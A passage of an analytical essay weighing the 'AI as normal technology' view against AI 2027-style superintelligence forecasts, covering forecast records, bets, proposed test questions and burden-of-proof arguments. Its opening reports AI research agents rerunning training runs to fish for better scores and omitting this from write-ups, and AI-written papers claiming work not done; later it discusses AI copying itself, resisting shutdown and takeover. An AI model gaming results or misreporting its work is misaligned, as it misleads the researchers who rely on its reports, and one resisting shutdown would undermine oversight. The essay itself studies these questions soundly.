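Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's didn't mention them. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps partly because they had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work.

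This result doesn't fit neatly into the division between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The agents failed to invent anything comparable, although having a number to improve and plenty of attempts should have suited them. A lack of ideas was only one obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released during the study, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra scored highest among the agents by partly rebuilding it, but neither model matched the original. Having a score to improve evidently isn't enough for agents to succeed when the improvement requires a new idea and careful work to make it succeed.

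Carnegie Mellon University tested AI systems on research outside AI, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Inc. Russia reports that nine systems worked on 15 open problems, and that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the specialists who supplied the problems. GPT-6 Astra, which was both a contestant and the judge, found breaches of scientific integrity in 114 of the papers, most often claims of work the system had not done. Human scientists agreed with Astra about the quality of the work only about two thirds of the time. Still, Astra produced 11 papers without a breach, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced only six. If that difference is real, such breaches are quickly becoming less common.

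Kapoor and colleagues say the chasm between the two kinds of task is growing. To show that, they would need at least two measurements of each kind, taken at different times. Their experiment so far provides only one measurement of open-ended research.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Arguments for a sudden change usually rely on recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan allows as an exception to the framework. But someone counting jumps could easily miss it, because even the AI Futures Project expects a steep curve without sudden breaks.

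The two camps do disagree about the slope. AI Impacts records a few changes of slope. For example, the airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, but in 1956 it began rising by 129. If Epoch AI's index rose by 28 points in a year instead of 14, that would be a similar but much milder sign of a change in slope.

How much AI can speed up research depends on the part it can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of some tasks may barely affect the whole. If AI makes a share *s* of the work a hundred times faster,

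overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ 100)

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

The argument is sound as long as a large share of the work remains slow. It weakens quickly as that share shrinks, and the companies' figures for it differ widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If those tasks were typical of all research and AI did its 46% instantly, the work as a whole would still go less than twice as fast. The success rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. According to The Decoder, Anthropic made a much bolder claim in June, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, although it also said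 that full self-improvement hadn't happened yet. If people's share of the work were 5%, the limit would be a twentyfold speed-up. But a few decisions can take up most of a researcher's week, so people's share of the work may be much larger than their share of the decisions.

A steeper index wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. METR (2026) points out that someone would first have to subtract the effects of human research and extra computing power. It also calls capability trends a lagging measure, since a gain shows up only once a finished model has it. To separate the causes, outsiders would need companies' figures on staff, computing and the use of agents. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to publish indicators of self-improvement.

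### What a repeat would have to show

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat their experiment regularly with newer models, and they have invited people who disagree with them to join the team. Their newsletter essay on the first round doesn't name a result that would count against their view. They write that if the obstacles to fully automated research turn out to be easy to remove, "we should expect dramatic returns to AI progress". But they add that other bottlenecks may appear after agents overcome the present ones, including some that nobody has recognised yet. With that reservation, they could keep their view even if agents passed every future round.

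A single accepted paper shouldn't count for much. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. If agents had a 10% chance of acceptance with each paper, they would get at least one acceptance in ten attempts 65% of the time.

A fairer rule would use ten unpublished papers, chosen jointly by people from both camps. Agents would pass if at least five of their papers earned a weak accept from reviewers who also read human papers and didn't know which were which. Agents with a 10% chance of a weak accept on each paper would pass about once in 600 contests, and agents with a 60% chance would pass 83% of the time. Passing would refute the claim that agents can't do open-ended AI research and make self-improvement considerably more likely.

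A pass by agents would not yet refute the forecast of no fast takeoff, because other bottlenecks would remain. The pace of progress would also have to change. One possible condition is that the Epoch index, under a fixed method, rises by at least 28 points in each of the two years after agents pass, while spending on staff and computing grows no faster than before. If that happened, the forecast of gradual progress would have failed, even if Narayanan invoked the exception for self-improvement.

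## Scoring both camps on the same questions

People who expect superintelligence soon have published far more dated predictions than Narayanan and Kapoor. Most are in *AI 2027* and later updates from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). Arguments that AI could kill everyone contain fewer dates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one such argument from a group of worried experts. They argued that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after people came, and concluded that humanity's prospects are grim once AI is much more capable than people.

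In the table, the first five claims come from *AI 2027* and the last three from the worried experts.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it | When anyone could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading AI company earns $55 billion a year | Dated forecast | Lower revenue | End of 2026 |
| AI makes AI software research go 1.9 times as fast | Dated forecast of something outsiders can only estimate | A credible estimate well below 1.9 | End of 2026, roughly |
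| AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Dated forecast | No superintelligence by the end of 2027 | January 2028 |
| Superhuman AI changes more in a decade than the Industrial Revolution did | Forecast without an agreed measure | A fairly ordinary economy ten years after such AI arrives | Late 2030s at the earliest |
| An AI trained to be honest may be honest only where its trainers can check | Causal claim | Proof from the model's internals that its honesty is general | When researchers can read those internals |
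| AI systems often develop goals that could lead to extinction | Causal claim without a date | Increasingly capable models that keep passing tests agreed beforehand | Year by year, but only for the weaker systems |
| Killing everyone would not stay difficult for an advanced AI | Claim without a date | Nothing that anyone could safely try | Never by experiment |
| AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Dated probability | Survival, but only weakly | 2101, if anyone is left |

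On the last claim, the worried experts put the chance of existential catastrophe by the end of 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics in the same study put it at 0.12%. If humanity reaches 2101 unharmed, the worried experts get a squared-error penalty of 0.04 and the sceptics get almost none. Extinction would reverse the result, but nobody would be left to record it, although survivors could do so if the catastrophe were a collapse. Survival would be only weak evidence for the sceptics, because its probability is 0.80 even if the worried experts' figure is right, compared with 0.9988 if the sceptics' is. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely to be right would end up only 56% confident in the sceptics' figure.

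### The record of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their own scenario by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed they had predicted, so that 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure for 2025 was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 by July 2026 as more data came in. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it between 0.7 and 0.9. At that speed, the scenario's takeoff would start between March and October 2027 instead of in January 2027.

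Lifland and Kokotajlo chose an average that lowered their own score, although people who grade themselves tend to be lenient. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 0.75 for 2025.

The next table compares some of the predictions with what happened. Two of the 2026 results come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

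| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company is valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
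| Coding time horizon, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | About six hours, if Todd's October estimate holds |

An AI's *time horizon* is how long a person takes to do the coding tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, or twenty times six hours. That is a little over four doublings, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo expected the horizon to double every four months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At that rate, AI would end the year about 17 months behind the scenario on this measure. Horizons get harder to measure as they lengthen, which may explain part of the gap.

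In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had still graded this prediction at 1.04. They compared it with a trajectory from the model behind the scenario, because the graph they had published contained an error. The grade against the published graph was 0.66. The lower grade is fairer, since the published graph was the prediction readers could see.

Critics also objected to the average itself. An article in Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up its own development, and that by Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that the grade was arguably too harsh. It had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before METR ran an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. It thought that by late 2025 the speed-up had reached about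 the level it had assumed for the start of the year. This makes the trend look better, but the forecast was still wrong about the starting level.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a similarly mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard also lists the evidence that would reverse each grade, which would be a useful addition to the other reviews.

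### Dates that moved both ways

Critics of the superintelligence view often say that its proponents just keep postponing the date. Kokotajlo's medians have moved in both directions.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers | Late 2029 |
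| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than its human researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The change of milestone makes this record hard to score, because the table doesn't show whether the AGI median of November 2025 and the programming medians of 2026 disagree. The scenario was also never his median. *AI 2027* describes the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than most of them expected.

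In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their latest revision mainly on a report by METR. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. They reckon AI is already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had it doing five months later. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

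The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which the same conversion turns into a range of 1.2 to 2.4. The low end of that range is no higher than the figure Lifland and colleagues assume for May in one of their calculations.

Their own model also failed a test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%, so a group that critics accuse of exaggeration was apparently too cautious. One of the new forecasts, a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, uses only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November. Those are fewer than one in 25 of the futures in Kokotajlo's version, and it is risky to rely on the rare successes of a model that has just forecast badly. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several of them use the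 same information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts "potential takeover by AIs" within 6 to 12 months. The prediction has a date, but because it says only "potential", an uneventful 2027 could not refute it, and Christiano would have to attach a probability for it to be scored.

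### The joint statement

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written by members of both camps, appeared in the magazine Asterisk.

Both camps agreed that AI might beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the world of 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently. They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything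 people can do, faster and more cheaply. Slow diffusion before then would therefore favour neither camp.

The statement also contains Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest condition for failure. They accept that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. They think strong AGI can't be built in a lab, because building it would require slow feedback from the real world. They also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, the *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement, had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

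According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. With a few weeks left, nothing has clearly met that condition, because agents have become much more capable but are still unreliable. He never said how reliable the assistant would have to be.

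The common ground has shrunk since then, and the two camps now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the workshop. AI's proofs in mathematics cast some doubt on the shared expectation about new science, although people chose the problems. Lifland and his colleagues can hardly expect the world of early 2029 to look familiar if they put the chance of fully automated white-collar work before 2028 as high as 65%.

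### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute had tried something similar in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts.

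Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. Both also gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

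The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant to this question, but attacking the wrong target doesn't show that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

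An invented example shows why the figure is so small. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that the dangerous ability will appear at 60%. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 22% if the ability appeared and lower it to 17% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of the ability appearing at 20%, and would move to 0.5% if it appeared and 0.025% if it didn't. If the real chance of the ability appearing is 40%, halfway between their estimates, the worried person ends up at 19% on average and the sceptic at about 0.2%. The gap of nearly 20 points between them shrinks by only 1.1 points.

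If both people had given the ability the same chance and that chance was right, the gap would not have shrunk on average, because neither would expect the answer to raise or lower their own belief on balance. So a question can bring two camps closer, on average, only if they give it different probabilities. Near-term economic effects and many measures of capability were poor cruxes. The worried participants cared most about evidence of progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about evidence of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

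Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from an earlier tournament with 169 people and finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, a project described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The main advantage of repeating the survey is that it shows who changes their mind and when. In 2026 the panel revisited a first-round question for the first time, on AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid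 progress by 2030, with AI better than people at software engineering and able to solve major medical problems by itself.

### A bet on ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do at the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet, including following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game and writing legal briefs without invented cases. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

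The bet has a date, a threshold, judges and a cost limit for each task. But three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI fails all three, Brundage loses even if it does everything else, so the outcome may depend on the judges' literary taste. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) counted the tasks AI had solved by September as "approximately zero". That looks too low, because one task is to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and AI now writes new proofs in such a form. But the bet requires success on all 20 papers, and the judges decide the result, not a participant like Marcus.

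Nine or ten successes would also do little to decide between the two camps, because the tasks measure capability. In February 2026, deBoer chose a better subject in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, where he proposed a three-year bet on how AI affects the world.

### Who underestimated progress

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

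| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Most panellists | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panellists | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
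| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters, and Todd | None yet | None yet |

Todd expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did, so the typical forecaster was even further off. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

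The errors aren't independent. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on every benchmark at once. The errors also depend on the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were close on most benchmarks but too high on SWE-bench Verified, at 88% against an actual 81%.

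Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that most of this doesn't count against them. They never forecast a score on FrontierMath, and their argument that AI's effects will be slow is compatible with rapid gains in capability. Revenue is closer to an effect, because customers have to pay it, but $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the American economy. The last row of the table fits their view and the AI Futures Project's about equally well.

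The errors count more against people who were calm because they expected AI capabilities to advance slowly. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and AI researchers who put the first great proof in 2054 presumably planned around that date. One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is vulnerable, their claim that some abilities require slow feedback from the real world. Each time AI gains one of these abilities without that feedback, the claim covers fewer abilities.

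In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* eerily accurate. Its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as Kokotajlo conceded. A takeover by AI depends on both the speed of research and how governments, voters and companies respond. One essay by one forecaster can't prove much, but it is a reason to trust *AI 2027* more on the speed of research than on the response.

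### Five questions for 2027 to 2030

A common set of questions should leave out benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and whether AI can book a flight to Paris, because the two camps expect much the same on these. The probabilities below are illustrative and don't come from either camp. The last two columns show how strongly each answer would favour one view over the other.

| Question, deadline and source | Normal technology view | Superintelligence view | "Yes" favours superintelligence by | "No" favours normal technology by |
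|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outside evaluator with inside access find that AI alone has at least tripled a leading company's pace of progress? End of 2028, METR or a government institute | 10% | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Does generative AI assist at least 20% of US work hours? Second quarter of 2029, the survey by Bick and colleagues | 15% | 45% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Does US employment in professional and technical services fall by at least 15% within two years? End of 2030, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 3% | 30% | 10 | 1.4 |
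| Does US output grow by at least 8% after inflation in 2028, 2029 or 2030? Bureau of Economic Analysis | 1% | 20% | 20 | 1.2 |
| Does an AI outside any test keep running for a week while its developer tries to stop it? End of 2030, METR or a government institute | 5% | 30% | 6 | 1.4 |

The rules need two exceptions. Growth in the year after a decline shouldn't count, because economies often rebound. The first question should be void if governments or companies agree to pause AI development, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no pause and the project is campaigning for one. The 20% threshold for work hours is slightly above the 18% that the panel's experts expect by 2030.

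If the questions were independent, five answers of "no" would favour the normal technology view by a factor of about 11, enough to move a reader from even odds to 92% confidence in that view. But they aren't independent, because without a large speed-up in research, the superintelligence view would also predict few job losses by 2030. Most of the evidence would therefore come from the first "no", which alone would move the reader from even odds to 75%.

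Narayanan and Kapoor might put the first question at 30% instead of 10%, since they take automated research seriously and mainly doubt that it would matter much. A "yes" would then favour the AI Futures Project by a factor of only 2.3. A "yes" on research by 2028 followed by "no" on both jobs and growth by 2030 would be more informative. It would mean that AI had greatly sped up its own development but the obstacles outside the lab had still held, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict and the AI Futures Project does not. In the 2025 statement, the two camps said they were still working together on measures that could distinguish between the futures they predict. Putting their own figures into a table like this one would be an easy way to start.

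## Who bears the burden of proof

Each side has argued that the other bears the burden of proof. In July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the burden of evidence "asymmetric". They argued that people who want governments to restrict AI because of a high risk of extinction have to justify their estimates of that risk, and they set aside the possibility that such estimates are too low. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argued that because of AI's record, the burden now falls on people who think there are things AI can't do.

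Both arguments could be right, because one concerns what governments may do (the practical burden) and the other concerns what people should believe (the epistemic burden). The two can differ greatly. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) points out that when a court frees a suspect for lack of proof, it treats the suspect as innocent without taking a position on whether that is true.

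### Whoever asserts must prove

A familiar rule puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. One person wants an investor to put money into a property, and another opposes it. If the investor stays in doubt, the money stays where it is, so the opponent wins without having to argue. Wigmore called the burden of proof "the risk of nonpersuasion".

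The first person carries this risk only because the investor does nothing when in doubt. If the investor had already arranged to buy unless someone objected, the opponent would carry it. Likewise, people who want to restrict AI carry the risk where companies may release new models without permission, but the companies would carry it under a licensing law. Because the rule's result depends on which law is already in force, the rule can't settle which law would be better or who is right about AI.

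The wording of the claims doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof either. To deny that AI will escape human control is to claim that every powerful system any company or government builds for decades will stay controllable. If the chance of losing control were 1% a year, the chance of keeping it for fifty years would be about 60%. Anyone who is 95% sure of fifty years of control must believe the yearly chance averages about 0.1% or less. That may be true, but it needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does. Only someone with no opinion about whether AI will stay controllable has no burden of proof.

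### Extraordinary claims

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) distinguish the duty to have good evidence for a belief from the duty to produce it in a discussion. When people only want to find out the truth, the duty to have evidence is the same for everyone, because whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount. For example, if the probability that AI stays controllable rises from 70% to 80%, the probability that it doesn't falls from 30% to 20%. Dare and Kingsbury similarly conclude that in a search for truth the burden is normally "on all of us alike".

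Evidence against a claim is evidence for its denial, but the normal technology view and the superintelligence view are two detailed theories, not a claim and its denial. Both would be false if AI transformed the economy within ten years and remained perfectly obedient, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Probability theory also allows people to start with different probabilities for the same claim. An extraordinary claim is one that looked improbable before the new evidence. A reader who starts at 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, while a reader who starts at 20% needs a ratio of 4. Both apply the same standard, but the first reader needs much more evidence to meet it. Dare and Kingsbury say the same about new scientific theories, whose supporters have more work to do because supporters of the old theory did theirs years ago.

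Dare and Kingsbury also describe what happens when scientists treat an old theory as the default. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting that a bacterium was linked to stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on excess acid. A controlled trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors demanded too much evidence for the new theory. They admit that doctors had better reason to be cautious about prescribing antibiotics, since the existing drugs worked and the antibiotics had side effects, but neither fact was a reason to doubt the bacterium's role.

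Two sides can fairly start from different probabilities if these come from evidence both can inspect and nobody counts that evidence twice. Suppose the history of technology persuades a reader to give a claim only a 5% chance, and new evidence is then found that is 57 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds move from 19 to 1 against the claim to 3 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 75%. A reader who still refuses to believe the claim because it is extraordinary is counting the history twice, since the 5% already reflected it.

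The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that the burden of proof belongs in such discussions at all. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports that they called its spread from law a "hasty transference". A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold that the evidence must pass. People who only want to know how likely something is don't need a threshold and can just revise their estimate, say from 30% to 35%. Hahn and Oaksford's objection seems right for most of the dispute about what AI will do, but not for the dispute about what governments should do.

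### Past technologies as the default

Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the examples of electricity, computers and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that, taken to its limit, this reasoning would rule out any change greater than all earlier ones. theahura adds that AI might also do the new jobs it creates, which electricity never could. theahura also argues that AI is fully general, whereas the car revolutionised transport without obviously affecting how baristas make coffee. This argument is weaker, since generality alone doesn't set AI apart from electricity, which did change how baristas make coffee.

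The choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a starting probability, can matter more than the history itself. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates the chance of failure in the next case as the number of past failures plus one, divided by the number of past cases plus two. If people have kept control of, say, 20 general-purpose technologies without a failure, the rule gives 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5%, for the next one. If the class is instead 1,000 inventions of every kind, also without a failure, the rule gives 0.1%, and neither class is obviously the correct one.

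Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in the 2024 essay that choosing a reference class comes down to the analyst's intuition. They considered the classes that others had used for AI catastrophe, including animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that none is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If so, past technologies can't show that people will keep control either. Narayanan and Kapoor can still consistently use electricity to forecast how fast AI will spread, but their confidence about control has to rest on their separate arguments about audits, monitoring and other safeguards.

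theahura thinks that "AI cannot do X" was once a reasonable *null hypothesis*, the assumption that researchers keep until the evidence goes against it, but that it no longer is. He has heard no good explanation of why AI could not do any given thing a person can. He also suggests how companies could teach AI almost any task, which is to pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. The proofs of 2026 support a large part of this argument. It would be odd now to start from a 5% chance that AI will master some new kind of computer work within a few years.

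But the shift in the burden of proof applies to claims about capabilities, and doesn't automatically extend to claims about jobs or catastrophe. theahura's argument that AI could take every job also assumes that AI will end up doing any job it can do better than people. Radiology is a reason to doubt that assumption, because the profession keeps growing despite capable AI.

An appeal to the lack of a good explanation is an *argument from ignorance*, which textbooks usually list as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some such arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Their strength depends on how likely people were to have found a counterexample if one existed. Suppose that, if there were a permanent obstacle to AI, researchers would have had a 30% chance of discovering it by now.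 Their failure to find one favours there being no obstacle by a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. If the chance of discovery was 90%, the ratio is 10. The same calculation applies to the reassuring argument that nobody has shown AI to be uncontrollable.

### Coercion needs reasons that people can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument for an uneven burden of proof is political. They hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for example, would have to explain to everyone who benefits from open models why they should give them up because of a speculative risk.

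In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a spectrum of government measures and argue that more extraordinary measures need stronger justification. They recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because it might help criminals. The government imposed export controls, proposed compulsory "backdoors" and started a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

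This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. Encryption was a false alarm, but governments have also responded too slowly to real dangers. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) cites a collection of such cases, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide.

The political argument also depends on treating permission as the default. When a government lets companies build powerful AI, it exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, including people who reasonably reject the belief that AI will stay controllable. If every policy had to rest on beliefs that no reasonable person rejects, the government could not justify either restricting AI or allowing it. A defender of the argument can answer that it is worse for a state to coerce people than to fail to protect them. Many people agree, but this is a view about the proper role of the state, and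 it doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask advocates of restriction where they would stop. Would they ban models that anyone can download, require approval for each release, or limit where AI researchers may travel? The advocates can also reasonably ask what evidence would persuade Narayanan and Kapoor to accept a licensing law.

### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle reverses the default burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, a version of the principle that a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, places the burden on whoever proposes a possibly harmful activity.

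Dare and Kingsbury defend this allocation with an example. A handyman's ladder is too short to reach the gutters he has come to clean, so the homeowner offers him another. The homeowner has to show that this ladder is safe, because a fall is much worse than a gutter full of leaves. Aijaz and colleagues add a condition that is important for AI, which is that the burden is uneven only if the alternative has no comparable downside. The ladder example meets this condition because staying on the ground is safe.

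Sunstein argues that regulators rarely have such a safe alternative. If every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, a strong precautionary principle forbids them all and so "leads in no direction at all". He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. For instance, they fear losses more than they regret missed gains, and they tend to think of nature as harmless.

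His objection applies to a halt in AI development, which could delay new medicines or leave defenders without tools that attackers already have. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if society relies mainly on keeping powerful AI in few hands, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could defeat that defence. Under the strong principle, advocates of a halt would have to prove that halting is safe, and they can't do that, just as the companies can't prove that continuing is safe.

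A weaker version of the precautionary principle avoids this objection. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version allows action before harm is proven, but it doesn't specify which measures to take.

Irreversibility also matters, because extinction is permanent, whereas a government can repeal a mistaken law. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that controls on AI would become a permanent expansion of government power. That is a real danger, but the restrictions on encryption did end. *Radical Optionality* assumes there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years, so it recommends keeping many policy options open.

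### How sure is sure enough

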